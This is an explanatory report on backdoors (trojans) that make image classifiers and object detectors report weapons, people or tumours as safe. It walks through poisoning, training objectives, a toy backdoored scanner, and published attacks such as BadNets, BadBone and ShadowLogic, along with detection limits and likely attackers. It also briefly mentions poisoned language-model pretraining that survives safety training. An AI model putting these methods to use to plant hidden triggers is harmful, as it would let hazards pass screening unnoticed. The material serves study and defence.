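# Backdoors that make recognition systems report dangerous objects as safe

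## What a backdoor is, and why a false "safe" matters

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects until a signal called the trigger appears in the input, and then it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. In image recognition, that answer can be "safe". For example, a scanner might classify a weapon as harmless, a camera system might fail to detect a person in plain view, or a diagnostic model might classify a tumour as normal tissue.

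The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a classifier that sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train such a model to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian, although a human observer would, if anything, take the patch as confirmation that the wearer is a soldier. People without the patch would still get the usual label.

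IARPA launched TrojAI, a multi-year programme on the problem, in 2019. The test teams trained 19,264 models for images, text, cybersecurity and other tasks, roughly half of them with a backdoor, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Research groups then tried to identify which models had backdoors.

### From an image to an alarm

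A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It takes in the brightness and colour of each pixel as numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces one raw score per class. A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the model in IARPA's example computes a raw score of 2 for "soldier" and 0 for "civilian". The shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the model outputs "soldier", the label with the larger share. A backdoor only has to make the "civilian" score the higher one when the patch is there. Training sets the constants in the arithmetic, and the backdoor is usually in those constants rather than in a line of code that a reviewer could find.

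An object detector returns a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each object it finds in an image. For one bag, it might return a laptop at 0.97, a bottle at 0.91 and a knife at 0.64. The operator sets an alarm threshold, say 0.5, and the system raises an alarm for every prohibited object whose confidence reaches it. Lowering the threshold catches more knives but also causes more false alarms, such as when the detector mistakes an umbrella for a knife.

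A classifier therefore reports an object as safe by giving the harmless class the top score, while a detector clears a bag by returning nothing above the threshold. To fool the detector, the attacker only needs to lower the knife's score from 0.64 to below 0.5 or make its box vanish. Reese and colleagues show a photograph of zebras in which one animal carries a trigger patch. The backdoored detector draws a box around every zebra except that one.

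### Four outcomes and two measures

If a system separates hazards from harmless items, a backdoor that makes it answer "safe" changes one of the four outcomes in the table. The table leaves out the ordinary mistakes any model makes.

| Item | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Alarm (correct) | "Safe" (a miss, and the attacker's aim) |
| Harmless item | "Safe" (correct) | "Safe" (correct) |

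People are unlikely to discover this kind of backdoor by accident, because when the trigger appears on a harmless item, the forced answer "safe" is also correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving system that reads a stop sign as an 80 km/h speed limit when a sticky note is on it. If such a note turned up on a sign by chance, somebody might notice a car behaving oddly. A trigger that forces the answer "safe", however, could go through a checkpoint on a thousand harmless bags without causing a visible error. IARPA writes that a trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise it would disrupt the system and make its users suspicious. An attacker whose backdoor answers "safe" can probably use a more common trigger, since its chance appearance matters only on a hazard.

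Some backdoors are even narrower. TrojAI's testers trained image models in which a trigger affected only one class. The equivalent in baggage screening would be a mark that makes the system report knives as safe but still raise the alarm for guns with the same mark.

Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that receive the attacker's answer. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write both as probabilities over a set of test images:

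- Clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]
- Attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

Here f is the model, x is an image, y is its true label, T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants. For detectors, Abbasi and colleagues measure the share of triggered images in which the attacker's intended fault occurs, such as a missed object.

When t is "safe", the attack success rate is meaningful only if it is measured on hazardous items and compared with the share of hazards that the model misses without the trigger. Suppose a test set has 900 images of harmless items and 100 of hazards. A faultless model with no backdoor would label the 900 harmless items "safe" with the trigger on them, so the formula would give a success rate of 90 per cent. If a model misses 4 knives in 100 without the trigger and 95 with it, the trigger caused the difference.

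Gao and colleagues point out that the backdoor stays inactive on test images without the trigger, so a buyer who checks only accuracy on those images cannot distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

### Other failures that look similar

An adversarial example also changes the input so that a right answer becomes a wrong one, but nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker exploits an existing weakness and usually computes a new alteration for each image. With a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger, trains the model to respond to it, and can then reuse it on many images.

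A universal adversarial patch is similar to a backdoor trigger. It is a single computed pattern that fools an untampered model on many different images. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor, but they distinguish the two because the patch's pattern depends on the model, whereas an attacker can choose any trigger, and because a trigger usually succeeds much more often.

Someone who inspects a finished model may see none of this. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that if a patch on an image causes strong misclassification, the cause could be a trojan or an adversarial example. TrojAI's testers therefore made their models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, to make planted triggers more distinct from discovered weaknesses.

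Attackers can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering training examples or their labels. They can also use poisoning simply to ruin the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that this kind of poisoning usually shows up in routine performance figures, because overall accuracy falls. A less noticeable variant, targeted poisoning, makes the model wrong about a few samples that the attacker selected at training time. It needs no trigger, but in most versions the attacker cannot extend the effect to a new item later, as an attacker with a backdoor trigger can.

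Any model will also miss some hazards through ordinary error, because of clutter, odd angles or thin training data. From the outside, a model that consistently mislabels one category may contain a backdoor or may just be a bad model. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme, and that the detection software had often found only a misclassification error. Unlike ordinary errors, a backdoor gives an attacker control. If a model misses 5 per cent of weapons at random, a smuggler is caught 19 times in 20 and cannot choose which attempt succeeds, whereas a working trigger lets him choose.

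### Why a miss stays hidden

People are much more likely to discover a screening system's false alarms than the dangerous objects it misses. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) describes how airport security officers examine X-ray images and send any bag that might hold a prohibited item to secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosives and a search by hand. A false alarm delays the passenger, but the search will normally reveal the error. A bag that looks harmless gets no such search, so if it contains a weapon, the weapon gets through and the checkpoint records the bag as harmless.

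A person still looks at every bag in this routine, so a bag is not cleared just because the software reports nothing. How much protection the officer adds depends partly on reliance, which Chavaillaz and colleagues define as the tendency to agree with an automated aid when it indicates that no target is present. They asked 30 certified screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in X-ray images, and gave about half of each group such an aid. The screeners relied on it more than the students did, though both groups said they trusted it about equally. This reliance did no harm in the experiment because the simulated aid never missed a target; its errors were false alarms and marks on the wrong object. A backdoored aid would miss targets, and the experiment did not test how many screeners would then have found the weapon on their own. Under alarm-only review, people see an image only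 after the software raises an alarm, so nobody would check the image of a bag whose weapon the software missed.

Medical researchers call the statistical side of the problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm some test results with a definitive examination, the gold standard, and leave others unconfirmed. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the exercise stress test for heart disease as an example. Some patients who test positive go on to coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, but very few who test negative do. In one example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, the verified sample included 97 of 6,745 people with a negative test, less than 2 per cent. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, doctors who apply the gold standard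 only after a positive result count too few false negatives and overestimate the test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches.

Suppose 1,000 hazardous items pass through a system that catches 900 and clears 100 as safe. Inspectors open every item that raised an alarm and a random 2 per cent of those that did not. They find the 900 and, on average, 2 of the 100. Their records then show that the system catches 900 of 902 hazards, or 99.8 per cent, when the true figure is 90 per cent. If an attacker's trigger gets another 50 hazards cleared, the inspectors can expect to find only one of them, and it will look like an ordinary error.

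Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how airports test for misses. Their systems insert stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of real bags and record how many the officers spot. Real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise lack regular feedback on their performance. At the airport in the study, officers spotted an average of 88 per cent of the inserted threats. But a good score is not evidence that the software is free of a backdoor, because the test measures the officers' performance and the inserted images would contain an attacker's trigger only by accident.

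### Two conditions for harm

A backdoor does damage only if someone plants it and someone later presents the trigger to the deployed system, together with a real hazard. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the testing data, meaning the inputs the model receives in use. They also note that an attacker can work through the source code instead, particularly when the owner outsources the training, so control of the training data is not strictly necessary.

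The attack requires both tampering with the model and presenting the trigger. If the trigger never appears, a backdoored model can seem normal for as long as it is in use. If the model hasn't been tampered with, a trigger patch won't make it report a dangerous object as safe, except by chance. The two acts can happen years apart and be carried out by different people, as long as whoever presents the trigger knows what it is.

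Triggers are harder to present in some settings than in others. According to IARPA, the attacker ideally uses a trigger that he can control in the system's surroundings, or one that exists naturally but is present only when he wants to manipulate the model. Soldiers who want to pass as civilians can sew on a patch. At a checkpoint, the person carrying the weapon has often packed the bag and could have put the trigger in it. A patient with a tumour normally wants the doctor to find it, so in a hospital somebody else would probably have to add the trigger before the image reaches the model.

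The chance that a backdoor lets a given hazard through is roughly the chance that the model contains the backdoor, multiplied by the chance that the hazard arrives with the trigger, multiplied by the attack success rate under working conditions. A laboratory success rate of 95 per cent estimates only the last factor, because in the laboratory test the model always contains the backdoor and the hazard always arrives with the trigger.

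## Who could plant a backdoor, and at what stage

Many people and organisations work on a recognition model before anyone relies on it. One group collects images and another labels them. A developer trains the model, often starting from another organisation's pretrained model, and a supplier delivers the finished file and later updates it. According to Gao and colleagues, an attacker can plant a backdoor at any stage except testing. The stages differ in what the attacker must control, how much knowledge the attack requires and what evidence it leaves.

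### Collecting and labelling the images

An attacker can poison data by getting altered examples into the training set, without access to the model or knowledge of its design. Many public datasets depend on volunteers or on images from the internet. Reese and colleagues describe a weakness that Will Pearce presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2023. Large image collections are sometimes spread across many servers, and some of the servers' owners let their domain names lapse. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain and put altered images at the old address, and developers who still trust the address will download them. A scanner manufacturer that takes all its X-ray images on its own machines would avoid this problem, unless it starts from a model that someone else trained on web images.

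A person who controls only the labels can also plant a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, whose trigger is something that already appears in some of the pictures, such as a red car. The attacker mislabels a small number of the pictures that contain the trigger, without changing the pictures themselves.

Poisoned examples stay in the dataset, so an inspector can look for them if the developer has kept it. For object detectors, *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) notes that a person can easily see when an annotation file lists a different number of objects than the image contains. Clean-label attacks leave less evidence because the attacker alters the images and every label remains plausible.

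### Training the model

A customer without the skill or computing power to train a model may send its data to an outside provider. Gao and colleagues consider this the easiest case for an attacker, because a malicious provider has all the data, picks the trigger and runs the training. Such a provider can usually reach an attack success rate close to 100 per cent and can train the model to pass known tests for backdoors. The customer's copy of the data stays clean, so checking it won't reveal the backdoor. The only trace is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

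An attacker can also tamper with the software that developers use for training, which often includes third-party packages. Gao and colleagues judge that this route requires the least access, since the attacker never sees the training data or the model's design, and that it could affect the most victims. However, it leaves altered code that a reviewer could find.

Some organisations train a model together without showing one another their data. Abbasi and colleagues report that a single malicious participant can insert a backdoor into the shared model by sending manipulated weight updates. The organiser cannot check that participant's images because they never leave the participant's computers.

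### Inheriting a backdoor from a backbone

A backbone is a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt to their own tasks. If its provider plants a backdoor, the adapted model may inherit it. The attack is harder if the provider doesn't know what the adapted model will be used for. Gao and colleagues describe an early attack in which the trigger lowered the adapted model's accuracy but could not make it give a chosen answer, because the attacker didn't know the new task's labels.

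*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a provider who knows the customer's task and has images similar to the customer's. The customer uses visual prompt learning, which leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and trains only a "prompt", in this case a border of pixels that the software adds around every image. A fixed mapping then translates the backbone's original classes into the customer's, so the score for a species of fish might count as the score for "automobile".

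The provider can't see the border that the customer will train, so he trains one himself as a stand-in. He then holds it fixed while he alters the backbone, and repeats both steps. Each time he alters the backbone, he tries to minimise a weighted sum of three errors:

L = γ·L(trigger) + β·L(clean) + α·L(original)

L(trigger) is the error on triggered images, measured against the label the attacker wants. L(clean) is the error on ordinary images from the customer's task, and L(original) is the error on the task the backbone was originally built for. The constants γ, β and α set how much each error counts. When Yang and colleagues kept only the trigger term, the attack worked on every image, but accuracy on the customer's ten-class task fell to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing, so a customer would have rejected the model at once.

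With all three terms, the backdoor was hard to notice. In a test with ResNet50, a common image model, and photographs of animals and vehicles, the adapted model gave the attacker's label to 98.66 per cent of triggered images, compared with 12.44 per cent for a clean backbone. Before adaptation, the trigger had no measurable effect, so a customer who tested the backbone as delivered would have found nothing wrong. Two of the six defences that Yang and colleagues tried detected none of the six backdoored models they examined.

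After adaptation, the backdoored backbone labelled 91 per cent of clean images correctly, against 52 per cent for the clean backbone, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A customer who compared the two on the customer's task would probably have chosen the backdoored one. Its accuracy on the original task fell only from 76 to 72 per cent.

The attack depends on how well the provider guesses the customer's task. When Yang and colleagues trained a backbone on a different collection of similar photographs, the success rate was still 97.64 per cent. When they used faces instead, it was 79.26 per cent, but the adapted model classified only 11.5 per cent of clean images correctly. The customer must also use prompt learning and should follow the provider's label mapping, and Yang and colleagues say the attack may work less well otherwise. They tested everyday photographs,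 house numbers and satellite images but not weapons or tumours, although the attack worked about equally well when they changed the target label from "automobile" to "cat".

### Altering the finished file

An attacker who can replace the model file may not need to train anything. Besides the weights, many file formats store a computational graph, which lists the model's operations and their order. In *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (October 2024), HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI, announced ShadowLogic, a way to put a backdoor in this graph.

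One of HiddenLayer's demonstrations used YOLO, a family of detectors that can process video in real time. HiddenLayer added a branch to the model's computational graph that removes a person from the results whenever the model detects both a person and a cup. The attacker needs the model file and some understanding of its structure, but no training data. HiddenLayer reports that the altered detector performed as well as the original, and it published a video comparison but no success rate. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), a later conference paper, concerns language models, so the evidence for the person detector is still a vendor's demonstration.

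This kind of backdoor is easier to detect than one in the weights, but only if someone inspects the file. The extra branch is visible in software that draws the model's graph, and comparing the file with the original, if one is available, would also reveal it.

### Updates and the running system

Customers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, which can weaken a backdoor. Two HiddenLayer researchers, Ring and Divyanshu, tested this in *Persistent Backdoors* (2025), using a small model that decides whether a camera image contains a person. They planted one backdoor in the model's graph and another by training on mislabelled images, then fine-tuned both models on clean data.

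| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacker's answer on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 77% | 36% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 77% | 100% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 77% | 100% |
| Backdoor from training | 67% | 74% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 77% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed the trained backdoor, leaving the model with the same 36 per cent score as the clean one, but did not remove the backdoor in the graph. The comparison probably overstates ShadowLogic's advantage. The trained backdoor was weak and lowered accuracy by ten points, and HiddenLayer sells a scanner that detects altered graphs. Abbasi and colleagues report that some backdoors in the weights survive fine-tuning.

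Each update also gives an attacker another chance to plant a backdoor, through new training data or a replacement file. The attacker might also act while the model is running. Gao and colleagues describe a program that shares a server with the model and exploits a hardware fault to change the weights in memory. Abbasi and colleagues cite models that appear clean until the attacker flips a single bit. An inspection before deployment would not find a backdoor that appears only afterwards.

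Companies that rent computing services also risk having an intruder tamper with their models. Researchers at the security firm Wiz gained access to customers' private AI files at the software company SAP, and to private models on Hugging Face, a large public repository of AI models. Reese and colleagues write that an attacker with the same access could have begun modifying models. They add that an intruder or an employee could do the same to models kept in-house.

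### Who has the motive and the access

Harm requires both planting the backdoor and presenting the trigger. The table shows which of these steps each of five kinds of attacker could normally carry out, based on their likely access rather than on recorded offences.

| Attacker | Likely motive | Could he plant the backdoor? | Could he present the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Getting goods past a checkpoint | Rarely, without inside help | Yes, he packs the bag |
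| Insider at the developer | Money, coercion or a grievance | Yes, through data, code or weights | Usually only with an accomplice |
| Supplier | A bribe or government pressure | Yes, with the widest access of all | Usually only with an accomplice |
| State | Espionage, sabotage or moving agents and weapons | Yes, through a supplier, a recruit or an intrusion | Yes, through its agents |
| Fraudster | Getting faulty goods or false claims accepted | Sometimes, if his submissions become training data | Yes, he submits the goods or images |

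Most of these attackers need a partner. A smuggler can't tamper with the manufacturer's training set, and a dishonest engineer who can may never carry anything through a checkpoint. A state is more likely to have both someone inside the manufacturer and someone to carry the object.

In some businesses, a fraudster might be able to plant a backdoor alone. Suppose a factory uses a camera system to inspect parts from a supplier, and retrains it on photographs of past deliveries. The supplier could put a mark on some faulty parts, then deliver more with the same mark after the retraining. The supplier would still need the factory to label the first marked parts as sound.

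Reese and colleagues regard insiders as a serious danger because insiders already have passwords and know the systems. Most of the examples they cite are alleged thefts, such as the case of former Tesla engineers accused of taking the company's driver-assistance code to a new employer. The example closest to a backdoor is a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code. If the report is accurate, even a junior employee can interfere with training, but the report is not evidence that the intern planted a hidden trigger.

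### What has happened outside the laboratory

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not yet appearing in real attacks, meaning they knew of no confirmed malicious backdoor in a deployed vision system. TrojAI's researchers had run their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* calls BadBone a laboratory demonstration and says that researchers have no record of it in deployed systems.

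The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, because detection methods are imperfect and misses tend to stay hidden. Reese and colleagues caution against treating the absence of known attacks as a guarantee of safety.

Reports of "malicious models" usually concern malware. Some model files can contain program code that runs when someone loads the file. According to Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models*, researchers found about 100 such malicious models on Hugging Face in February 2024, and a fifth of them opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer. This code attacks the computer and doesn't have to change how the model classifies an image. But these cases show that criminals upload tampered models to public repositories, and a vision backdoor could be spread the same way, though nobody has confirmed a case.

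Spam filtering is a closer parallel. Kaspersky describes attackers who marked tens of thousands of spam emails as legitimate so that Gmail's filter would let more spam through. They poisoned labels with the same aim as a smuggler using a backdoor, to get harmful items accepted as safe. However, they tried to change how the filter classified email in general and had no secret trigger.

### How practical the attacks are

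For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out what access an attacker would have. They found that all six kinds of attack they studied, including backdoors, were relevant in practice, but that research on backdoors often assumes an attacker can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. This criticism applies mainly to outsiders who poison data and has little bearing on a supplier who trains the whole model.

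Other sceptics argue that criminals choose simpler methods. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS. Among other objections, it argues that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals and that some were carried out by academics without malice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues whose slogan is "Real attackers don't compute gradients." Gradients measure how small changes to an input would shift a model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had used them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point and argues that the most practical attacks on network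 security systems are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

That evidence is about adversarial examples and applies only partly to backdoors. BadBone requires elaborate training, but a labeller can misclassify red cars, or someone can add a branch to a model's graph, without computing anything. The broader argument that attackers have simpler options is stronger. A smuggler with one package could bribe an officer to wave it through, which is simpler than corrupting a manufacturer's software. A backdoor makes more sense for a group that expects to use it repeatedly, or at many sites with the same model.

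Research on small poisoning rates weakens Kaspersky's objection that an attacker must alter a lot of data unnoticed to poison a large model. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks with a poisoning rate of only 0.005 per cent, or 50 examples in a million, but do not say what kind of model was attacked. Their other low figures come from language models. In one study, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text used in initial training had effects that survived later safety training for three of four attack goals. For the simplest goal, making the model useless on command, 0.001 per cent was enough.

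The vision experiments described above don't show that an outsider could succeed with so few examples. Yang and colleagues reached 98.60 per cent with 1,000 triggered images, about 2 per cent of the 52,000 in that training run. But they controlled the training and weighted the errors on those images as heavily as the errors on all the ordinary images from the customer's task combined. Someone who slips pictures into another company's dataset can't do that. Ring and Divyanshu mislabelled 30 per cent of their images of people and reached only 74 per cent.

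Even if a few images are enough to plant a backdoor, an outsider has trouble finding out whether it works. Grosse and colleagues found that companies generally either let people query a model and see its answers or give them no access. A smuggler who cannot query the scanner's model learns nothing by sending a harmless bag with the trigger through a checkpoint, because "safe" is the correct answer for that bag. He has to test the backdoor with something prohibited and risk getting caught.

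## How a classifier learns to call a hazard safe

An attacker who poisons data supplies only examples. The ordinary training procedure turns them into a hidden rule, just as it turns thousands of labelled pictures into the ability to recognise a knife.

### The training objective

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer for an image is from the image's label. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. If the label is "weapon", the loss is 0.05 when the model gives "weapon" a probability of 0.95, and 3.0 when it gives a probability of 0.05. The training software adds up the losses for all the images and adjusts the model's weights step by step to reduce the total.

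Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers, write the objective for a poisoned training set as two sums. For a backdoor that clears hazards, it becomes:

Total loss = Σ loss( f(x), y ) + Σ loss( f(T(x)), "safe" )

The first sum covers the ordinary images x with their true labels y. The second covers the poisoned images, which show hazards with the trigger added and are labeled "safe".

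Training minimises the total of two sums, the model's errors on ordinary images and its errors on hazard images that carry the trigger and are labelled "safe". If the network can detect the trigger, and the ordinary images rarely show a weapon with it, the model reaches the lowest total by recognising hazards in general but answering "safe" when a hazard carries the trigger. Such a model looks normal because an honest developer would also minimise the first sum, and a buyer who tests the model on clean images is measuring the same kind of error.

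### A toy scanner

Suppose a scanner's model reduces every image to two facts. The value h is 1 if the bag holds a weapon and 0 if not, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The model computes a hazard score:

z = −3 + 6h − 8ht

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score z into a probability that the bag is hazardous. The scanner raises an alarm when that probability reaches 50 per cent.

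| Item | h | t | z | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Harmless, with trigger | 0 | 1 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Weapon | 1 | 0 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Weapon, with trigger | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.7% |

A clean model would use z = −3 + 6h. Without the trigger, t is 0, so the last term disappears and the two rules are identical.

Training favours the backdoored rule because it gives a lower total loss. Suppose ten of 1,000 training images are poisoned. Under the clean rule, each of the 990 ordinary images has a loss of 0.049 and each poisoned image a loss of 3.05, for a total of 78.6. The poisoned images, 1 per cent of the data, account for 39 per cent of that total. Under the backdoored rule, the ordinary images have the same loss and the poisoned ones have almost none, so the total falls to 48.2.

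The product ht is easy for a network to compute. A single artificial neuron that outputs max(0, h + t − 1) gives 1 when the weapon (h = 1) and the trigger (t = 1) are both present, and 0 otherwise. A real network starts from pixels rather than from the values of h and t, so it has to learn to recognise the trigger as well as the weapon. Finding out how readily it does so requires experiments.

### BadNets

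According to Abad and colleagues, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper on backdoors in image classification. It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the network's design and accepts the trained network only if it is accurate enough on test images withheld from the trainer. Because the design is fixed, the trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger, and has to train the specified network to detect it. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training set.

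BadNets began with handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in one corner as the trigger. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, a network learned to read the first digit as the second when the pixel was present. The networks gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91 per cent of triggered images, and their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor. The test was easy because that corner was always dark in the ordinary images, so nothing else could be mistaken for the trigger.

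The road-sign experiment was harder. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that picks out regions of a photograph and classifies each one, with 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They digitally added one of three stickers, each about the size of a sticky note, to images of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". The signs appeared at many sizes and angles, so the stickers did too.

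| Measure | No backdoor | Yellow square | Picture of a bomb | Picture of a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Average accuracy on clean images | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |

The stickers alone don't explain the errors, because in a related test a network without the backdoor still classified 81.3 per cent of stop signs with the yellow square correctly. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, though a single photograph is weak evidence about how triggers work in the physical world.

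Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' average accuracy as comparable to the honest network's. But with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, and a customer who checked each class separately might have questioned the drop. "Speed limit" was the attacker's target label, as "safe" would be at a checkpoint, so a similar loss in a scanner would probably cause more false alarms.

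The backdoor also still had some effect after retraining. Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored US network, whose trigger caused a random wrong answer, and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly but only 61.6 per cent of those with the trigger. A network built from a US network without a backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the part of the backdoored US network that responded to the trigger, the Swedish network's accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on signs with the trigger and 68.3 per cent on clean ones. The attacker could therefore lower the Swedish network's accuracy but could not choose which wrong answer it gave.

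### What the network learns

Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their road-sign networks that were active only when the trigger was present. The neurons were in the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that extracts visual features. They play the same role as t in the toy scanner.

Abad and colleagues compared clean and backdoored networks using Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that contribute most to a label. On clean images, the marked regions were similar for both kinds of network. When they added the trigger, the marked region moved to the trigger in three of the four backdoored networks they examined and stayed in place in the clean ones. The fourth was AlexNet, where the backdoor had worked poorly in most tests.

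If some neurons served only the backdoor, a defender could simply delete them. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, doubt that this separation is typical, arguing that nothing in the usual training procedure pushes a network to keep normal and backdoor functions in separate neurons. The groups of neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign networks may therefore not exist in other networks.

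### Backdoors for every class and for one class

A backdoor can apply to every class or only to some. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker's plan as a function φ that assigns a new label to each true label y. If the backdoor acts on every class, φ(y) is always the same target label. A source-specific backdoor changes the label of only one class, such as knives.

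Whether a backdoor trigger works on every class of object or only one matters when the model distinguishes several hazards. If the only labels are "hazard" and "safe", it hardly matters, since a harmless item is labelled "safe" either way. A smuggler who carries knives needs a trigger that works on knives. If it also hides guns and explosives, anyone who happens to test the system with a gun that carries the backdoor trigger could notice the fault.

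Source-specific backdoors suit the hazard case, but they are hard to confine to the intended objects. A second rule for the toy scanner, z = −3 + 6h − 8t, lets the trigger lower the score of any item. It gives exactly the same scores as the first rule on ordinary harmless items, ordinary weapons and weapons with the trigger. If the attacker adds the trigger only to weapons, the training data contain only these three cases, so both rules have the same loss. Similarly, if the attacker puts the trigger only on knives, the data don't determine how the model will score a gun with the trigger.

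Xiang and colleagues measured this spill-over, which they named "collateral damage", using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They added 1,000 pictures of cars, each with a faint trigger and the label "truck", to the 50,000 training images. They trained 25 networks with a trigger that slightly changed four pixels and another 25 with a barely visible pattern over the whole image. On average, the networks classified about 97 to 98 per cent of triggered cars as trucks, and their accuracy on clean images was within 0.3 percentage points of an unpoisoned network's.

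Xiang and colleagues then added the trigger to test images from the eight classes that the attack was not meant to affect. Many of the networks also classified a large share of images from at least some of these classes as trucks. The paper presents the rates as a distribution and gives no average, so it doesn't establish how common severe spill-over was. It gives a precise figure only for the classes that the researchers' detection method mistook for the attacker's chosen class. In each of those, the networks classified more than 88.4 per cent of images with the trigger as trucks.

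Xiang and colleagues attribute the spill-over to some classes resembling the one the attacker chose. By that reasoning, a backdoor for one type of knife would be more likely to affect other knives than bottles of liquid explosive, though the experiment did not test weapons. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reduce the spill-over by including images of the other classes that contain the trigger but have their correct labels. In the toy scanner, such images would give the two rules different losses. They would also put more copies of the trigger in the dataset for an inspector to find.

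A source-specific backdoor can also escape detection methods designed for backdoors that work on every class. Xiang and colleagues tested a well-known method of this type, Neural Cleanse. In its standard setting, it identified all 25 networks with that kind of backdoor, but only 9 of the 25 with the four-pixel car trigger and 4 of the 25 with the faint pattern. It also wrongly flagged 4 of 25 clean networks. Xiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the weakness follows from Neural Cleanse's assumption that a trigger works on every class.

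### False labels and clean labels

All the poisoned images described so far carry false labels, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit" or a car labelled "truck". Researchers call this dirty-label poisoning, and Abad and colleagues note that most published attacks use it. It is the most direct way to create the second sum in the objective, but an inspector can find the wrong labels. An inspector who checked 500 random labels in the training set that Xiang and colleagues poisoned could have expected to find about ten of the mislabelled cars.

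Someone checking the training data might not recognise mislabelled images as an attack. Large datasets contain honest mistakes, and a tired labeller could easily mistake a car for a truck or overlook a thin blade in an X-ray image. A cluster of errors that all label weapons as safe would be more suspicious.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes images but leaves every label correct. To make a scanner clear weapons, he could add the trigger to pictures of harmless bags, which are already labeled "safe". An inspector who compares each picture with its label would miss the attack, because the bags are harmless and the labels are correct.

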